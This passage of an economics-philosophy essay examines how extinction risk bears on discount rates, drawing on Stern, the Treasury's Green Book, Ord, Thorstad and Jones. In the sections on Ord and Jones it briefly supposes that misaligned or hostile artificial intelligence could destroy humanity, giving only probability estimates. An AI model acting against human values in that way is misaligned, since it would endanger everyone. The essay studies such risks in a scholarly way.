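In the numerical example with δ at 2%, consumption fell below the maximin level of 60 around year 180 and was down to 5 by year 500. If the whole 2% were an annual risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last fifty years. It would have about a 3% chance of reaching year 180 and a 1 in 22,000 chance of reaching year 500, so capital set aside for people in year 500 would almost certainly go unused.

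Basing the discount rate on extinction risk answers the complaint that discounting favours earlier generations. The planner gives a person living in year 500 the same weight as anyone else who lives, and allocates them less only because they might never exist. But if people do survive until then, they will be exactly as poor, and suffer just as much, as if their ancestors had discounted at the same rate out of impatience.

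A defender can reply from the original position, where a chooser would gladly accept a tiny risk of being born in year 500 in return for a good chance of being born in the prosperous first century. Yaari's consumer makes a similar bet by spending freely despite the chance of living to ninety-five, but risks only their own old age. In the depletion problem, the early generations benefit and different people bear the loss. The reply will satisfy those who think a gamble that was fair beforehand justifies its result, but not those who, like Rawls, want a plan that each person could accept from their own place in it.

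The survivors would also have some difficulty objecting to the plan. Because the hazard is constant, people in year 180 can still expect humanity to last only fifty more years, however long it has already lasted. If they accept the five premises, they will continue the plan and leave their own successors poorer still.

But people alive in year 500 should doubt that the hazard is really 2% a year. Suppose the planner begins 99% sure of that figure and gives a 1% chance to a hazard of 0.1% a year. Humanity is more than 13,000 times as likely to survive five hundred years under the lower hazard, so people in year 500 would be over 99% sure that the hazard had been 0.1%.

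The planner can foresee this. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance of reaching year 500 is about 0.6%, more than a hundred times what it would be if the hazard were known to be 2%. The correct discount rate starts just under 2% and falls toward 0.1% over the centuries. A planner who applies a flat 2% therefore gives people in later centuries less weight than the risk of extinction justifies, because if those people exist, the danger was most likely smaller than it seemed.

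The problem remains even if the hazard is known from the start to be 0.1%. Consumption then falls below 60 around year 5,300, which humanity has about a 1 in 200 chance of reaching. If humanity survives longer, consumption keeps falling toward zero.

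## How large the rate is, and what changes when choices affect survival

Nobody has measured the hazard of human extinction, but it is easy to work out what any proposed figure implies.

| Yearly hazard | Chance that humanity lasts a century | Years it has even odds of lasting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 6,900 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 690 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 140 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 2% | 14% | 35 |
| 5% | 0.7% | 14 |

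The best-known figure is 0.1%, from the Stern Review, the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change. Stern rejected impatience as a reason for discounting and based δ entirely on the chance of extinction. He thought even 0.1% rather high, remarking that if the risk had always been that great, it would be surprising that humanity had lasted so long.

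Economists commonly use discount rates between 1% and 5%, which extinction risk alone cannot justify. If the risk of extinction were 1% a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting another 69 years. If it had been that high for the ten thousand years since farming began, the odds against humanity surviving until now would have been about 10^43 to one. In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the much longer record of *Homo sapiens* to conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, or 0.007%. That record is little help in estimating the dangers people have created since 1945, so a figure as high as Stern's has to be based mainly on those dangers.

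The rest of a usual discount rate must come from expected growth, impatience, or something like Bommier and Zuber's aversion to catastrophe. Stern's consumption discount rate was 1.4%, of which 1.3 points came from growth. At that rate, a euro of climate damage a century from now counts for about 25 cents today, compared with less than one cent at 5%.

### The Treasury's catastrophe term

For many years the British Treasury has added ten times as much to its discount rate for catastrophe as Stern did. Its manual for judging public projects, the Green Book, uses a formula like the one for the consumption discount rate, with an extra term, L, for "catastrophic risk". HM Treasury's February guidance, *Discounting* (2026), gives a rate of 3.5%, made up of 2% for growth, 0.5% for impatience and 1% for L. For projects lasting more than fifty years, the guidance follows Stern in requiring a second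 calculation that
leaves out the 0.5% but keeps L.

The Treasury's guidance describes L as an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as natural disasters, plus a small premium because public projects tend to pay off when people are already better off. If L were purely a hazard of extinction, it would imply that humanity had a 37% chance of surviving the century.

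In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) complained that L mixed existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of obsolescence in unspecified amounts. They recommended a formula with no term for extinction. It would keep the 1%, but purely as a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy. Projects that help in a disaster, such as pandemic preparedness, would get an L of −0.5%. The formula would also subtract half a percentage point from the underlying rate for all projects, because the possibility of a severe economic disaster makes saving more valuable, just as the risk of losing half their cake did for the cake-eaters.

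The government cut the headline rate to 3% in its 2026 Budget. According to the University of York (2026), it accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Separating the risks makes sense because a society can outlive the people who use a bridge, and the bridge can become obsolete while a hospital remains useful.

The philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo defends a wider allowance in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019), which permits a planner to discount for any event that meets two conditions. The policy must not affect the event's probability, and once the event has happened, the earlier choice of policy must make no difference to what follows. The weight on a future benefit is then the planner's probability that the policy still matters at that date, which Derek Parfit called a "probabilistic discount rate". Extinction normally meets both conditions, but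 a plague unrelated to the climate does not, because earlier policies may have changed how many people there are to infect.

Tyler Cowen and Parfit had objected that if probability is what matters, planners should discount for probability, not time. Mintz-Woo replies that a rate is simpler because planners then don't have to value outcomes such as extinction. A rate works for extinction, which ends every project at once, but less well for events that affect only some projects. A cheap way of removing carbon dioxide from the air might make today's emission cuts pointless while leaving a new reservoir as useful as ever. Each policy would then need its own rate, so it seems clearer to include such risks in the forecast of the policy's benefits, as Freeman and Groom would do for obsolescence.

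### When nobody knows the hazard

Suppose a planner thinks the extinction hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year. The average is about 0.5%, and a constant hazard at that rate would give humanity an 8% chance of reaching year 500. Under the planner's actual beliefs, the chance is about 48%, because humanity has a 95% chance of lasting that long under the low hazard and less than a 1% chance under the high one. The expected hazard falls the longer humanity lasts, as in the earlier example of an unsure planner. It drops from about 0.5% today to 0.28% after 100 years and about 0.02% after 500.

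In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman reached the corresponding result for uncertain interest rates, concluding that planners should discount the far future at the lowest possible rate. Economists have since argued about whether he averaged the right quantity. This problem doesn't arise with hazards, because the chance of survival is the average of the chances under each hypothesis.

Uncertainty is also why the Treasury's rates decline with time, though here it is mainly uncertainty about growth. The February schedule falls from 3.5% to 3% after thirty years and to 2.5% after seventy-five. Using British consumption data from 1830 to 2025, Freeman and Groom found support for a smaller decline of 0.75 percentage points over a century. Beyond 125 years, they would have analysts model welfare directly instead of using standard rates, because small changes in assumptions then change the answer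 enormously.

Extinction discounting is even more sensitive. Under the even-odds beliefs, humanity's expected survival time is 5,050 years, of which the low hazard contributes 5,000. If the planner also assigns a one-in-a-thousand probability to a hazard of one in a billion a year, the expected survival time rises by about a million years. The weight of the very distant future therefore depends almost entirely on the most optimistic hypothesis the planner takes seriously, about which we have the least evidence.

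### When policy changes the hazard

Governments can track asteroids and regulate dangerous research, so the extinction hazard depends partly on their choices. A planner who can change the hazard is therefore also choosing the discount factor.

If every year that humanity survives is worth u, the expected value of the future is

∫ u e^(−ht) dt = u/h.

With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the future is worth a thousand years at the present level. A policy that permanently halves the hazard doubles that value. An appraisal with a fixed discount rate would leave out this gain completely, because the policy doesn't raise anyone's consumption in the years humanity would have reached anyway.

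A small permanent reduction in the hazard is also worth more when the hazard is already low. Lowering it by 0.05 percentage points adds a thousand years of value if it starts at 0.1%, but only about five years if it starts at 1%.

The planner must now also decide how good a life must be to count as better than no life. When the hazard was exogenous, any fixed value for never existing led to the same plan. In the earlier numerical example, with consumption of 60 and η = 2, suppose people could permanently give up 1% of their consumption for a permanently lower hazard. If a life at a consumption of 10 is neutral, the exchange is worthwhile once the hazard falls by 0.2% of its level. If the neutral point is 50, the hazard must fall by 5%. A planner who keeps the utility function −1/c and counts nonexistence as zero would want the hazard to be as high as possible.

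### Ord, Thorstad and the time of perils

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He gives natural causes one chance in 10,000, engineered pandemics one in 30 and artificial intelligence that does not share human values one in ten. A one-in-six chance over a century is equivalent to a hazard of 0.18% a year, nearly twice Stern's figure. Ord's definition covers any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, including a collapse or a tyranny from which it never recovers. People would survive some of these catastrophes, so only part of the 0.18% belongs in an extinction discount rate.

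Ord argues that since the first nuclear test in 1945, humanity has had the power to destroy itself without the wisdom to avoid doing so. He thinks that within a few centuries it will either bring this risk under control or succumb to it. If it succeeds, it could last for millions of years, so he regards reducing the risk as one of today's most important tasks. He also gives reasons that do not depend on adding up future utility, namely what people owe to their ancestors and the possibility that humanity is the only intelligent life in the universe.

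The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that the risk is high. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he shows that this does not make reducing it astronomically valuable, and may do the opposite. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk in every century is r. If humanity gets through this century, the value of this century and all later ones is

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r.

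Removing a fraction f of this century's extinction risk r raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Surviving is worth v/r, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv.

If the risk of extinction is the same every century, the value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. In a more dangerous world, removing a tenth of this century's risk is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is likely to be shorter. Whether the risk is 20% a century or 0.2%, the gain is a tenth of one century's value, and removing this century's risk entirely is worth one century's value. That is a lot by ordinary standards, but not so much that it must outweigh every other use of the money. Ord sets out this constant-risk model in an appendix to his book, but he treats it as a cautious starting point because he expects later centuries to be better and safer.

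If successive centuries are worth v, 2v, 3v and so on, the gain becomes fv/r. With a risk of 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is still worth only half as much as the present century. The gain can be much larger if later centuries are safer, as the following figures show for the same reduction, with every century again worth the same.

| Risk per century | Gain, in centuries of value |
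|---|---|
| 20% forever | 0.1 |
| 20% in this century and the next, then 1% | 1.6 |
| 20% in this century and the next, then 0.01% | 160 |
| 20% for twenty centuries, then 0.01% | 3 |
| 20% for fifty centuries, then 0.01% | 0.1 |

The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present dangerous period a "time of perils". The gain is astronomical only if this period is short and the safety that follows is close to complete. Ord assigns a risk of 0.01% a century to natural causes alone, so the large figure in the table requires almost every human-made danger to disappear.

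Thorstad finds no good reason to expect this. Settlements on other planets, for example, would help against an asteroid but much less against hostile artificial intelligence. Ord is more hopeful, and guesses that humanity has about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and achieving something close to its best future. Given a one in six risk this century, that implies at least a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all later centuries combined. So he must expect the danger to fall steeply, and his estimates allow for people taking it more seriously than they do now.

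Someone who shares most of Thorstad's doubts could still reach Ord's conclusion. A planner who gives only a 1% chance to the scenario worth 160 centuries expects a gain of 1.6 centuries from it, sixteen times the gain under constant risk. Thorstad's conclusion holds only if such a scenario is very improbable. But his argument does show that anyone who claims astronomical value must defend more than a high estimate of today's risk. They must also defend optimism about distant centuries, which is poorly supported and which also dominates the discount rate when the hazard is uncertain.

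In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell give an economic reason why the danger might pass. In their model, new technology raises consumption and can also raise the hazard, which society can lower by giving up some consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. Under the best policy, the hazard typically rises and then falls, and faster growth shortens the dangerous period. Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's earlier version tied risk to consumption, whereas engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence do not become dangerous because people consume more. The newer version links risk to technology itself, which answers part of the objection. Its conclusion still depends on governments acting well and safety measures working.

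In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers a different trade-off, in which artificial intelligence raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction. With η = 1, society would use AI for about forty years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction over that period. With η at 2 or more, utility has an upper limit, so wealth cannot compensate for much risk, although people would accept more risk in return for large medical gains. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones found that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk was worthwhile in most of his simulations, even with no weight on future generations. A substantial effort may therefore be justified whichever side is right about the time of perils.

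### When discounting brings on the end

A discount rate can also cause extinction. In Koopmans's *Proof for a Case where Discounting Advances the Doomsday* (1974), the population lasts longest if everyone consumes the minimum until the stock runs out. But Koopmans gives life at the minimum a utility of zero, so this longest possible history has no value.

A planner who does not discount chooses the constant level of consumption at which each unit of the stock yields the most utility. This level is above the minimum needed to survive, so even this planner accepts extinction earlier than necessary. A planner who discounts starts with higher consumption and lets it fall to that same level just as the stock runs out. A higher discount rate makes consumption fall more steeply and brings extinction sooner.

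For example, suppose people need to consume at least 1 unit a year to survive, the stock is 1,000 units, and utility is the square root of consumption above the minimum. People could survive for 1,000 years by consuming only the minimum. Without discounting, the optimal plan is to consume 2 units a year, which lasts 500 years. At a discount rate of 0.1%, consumption starts at 3.2 units a year and the stock lasts about 396 years. At 1%, consumption starts at 19 units a year and the stock lasts about 145 years.

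The discount rate could itself be an allowance for extinction risk. If the 0.1% is Stern's hazard, the planner brings inevitable extinction forward by about a century because there is a one in three chance that something else will have killed everyone by then. This is consistent with discounting for extinction risk, since the planner's choices do not change that outside hazard, but it is a strange way to respond to the danger of extinction.

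In *On Some Problems in the Formulation of Optimum Population Policies when Resources are Depletable* (1982), Swapan Dasgupta (not the Dasgupta of the depletion model) and Tapan Mitra let the planner choose population size as well. They found that a planner who discounts ends humanity in finite time. The cake-eating problem suggests why. The longer a unit of consumption is saved, the more utility it must provide to be worth saving, and this threshold rises at rate δ. If a life worth living requires some minimum consumption, one more life eventually adds too little utility to justify saving the resources it needs.

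A planner may choose a finite number of generations even without discounting. Nakano and Nishimura (2026), in *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, let the planner choose how many generations will live. They count an additional life as an improvement only if its utility exceeds a critical level, which they set above the level at which life is worth living for that person. In one of their examples without discounting, the planner has a stock of 150 that neither grows nor spoils, and people reach the critical level at a consumption of 1. The best plan is 55 generations consuming about 2.7 each. In a productive economy the best plan may be endless, but this can be sensitive to small changes. Lowering the exponent on capital in the production function from 0.992 to 0.991 shortens the horizon from endless to 117 generations.

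Nakano and Nishimura call such an end "altruistic termination", because it can prevent lives below the critical level. That description does not fit the simple example, where the same stock could support a hundred generations at a consumption of 1.5, all above the critical level. The planner gives up 45 of those generations to make the others richer.
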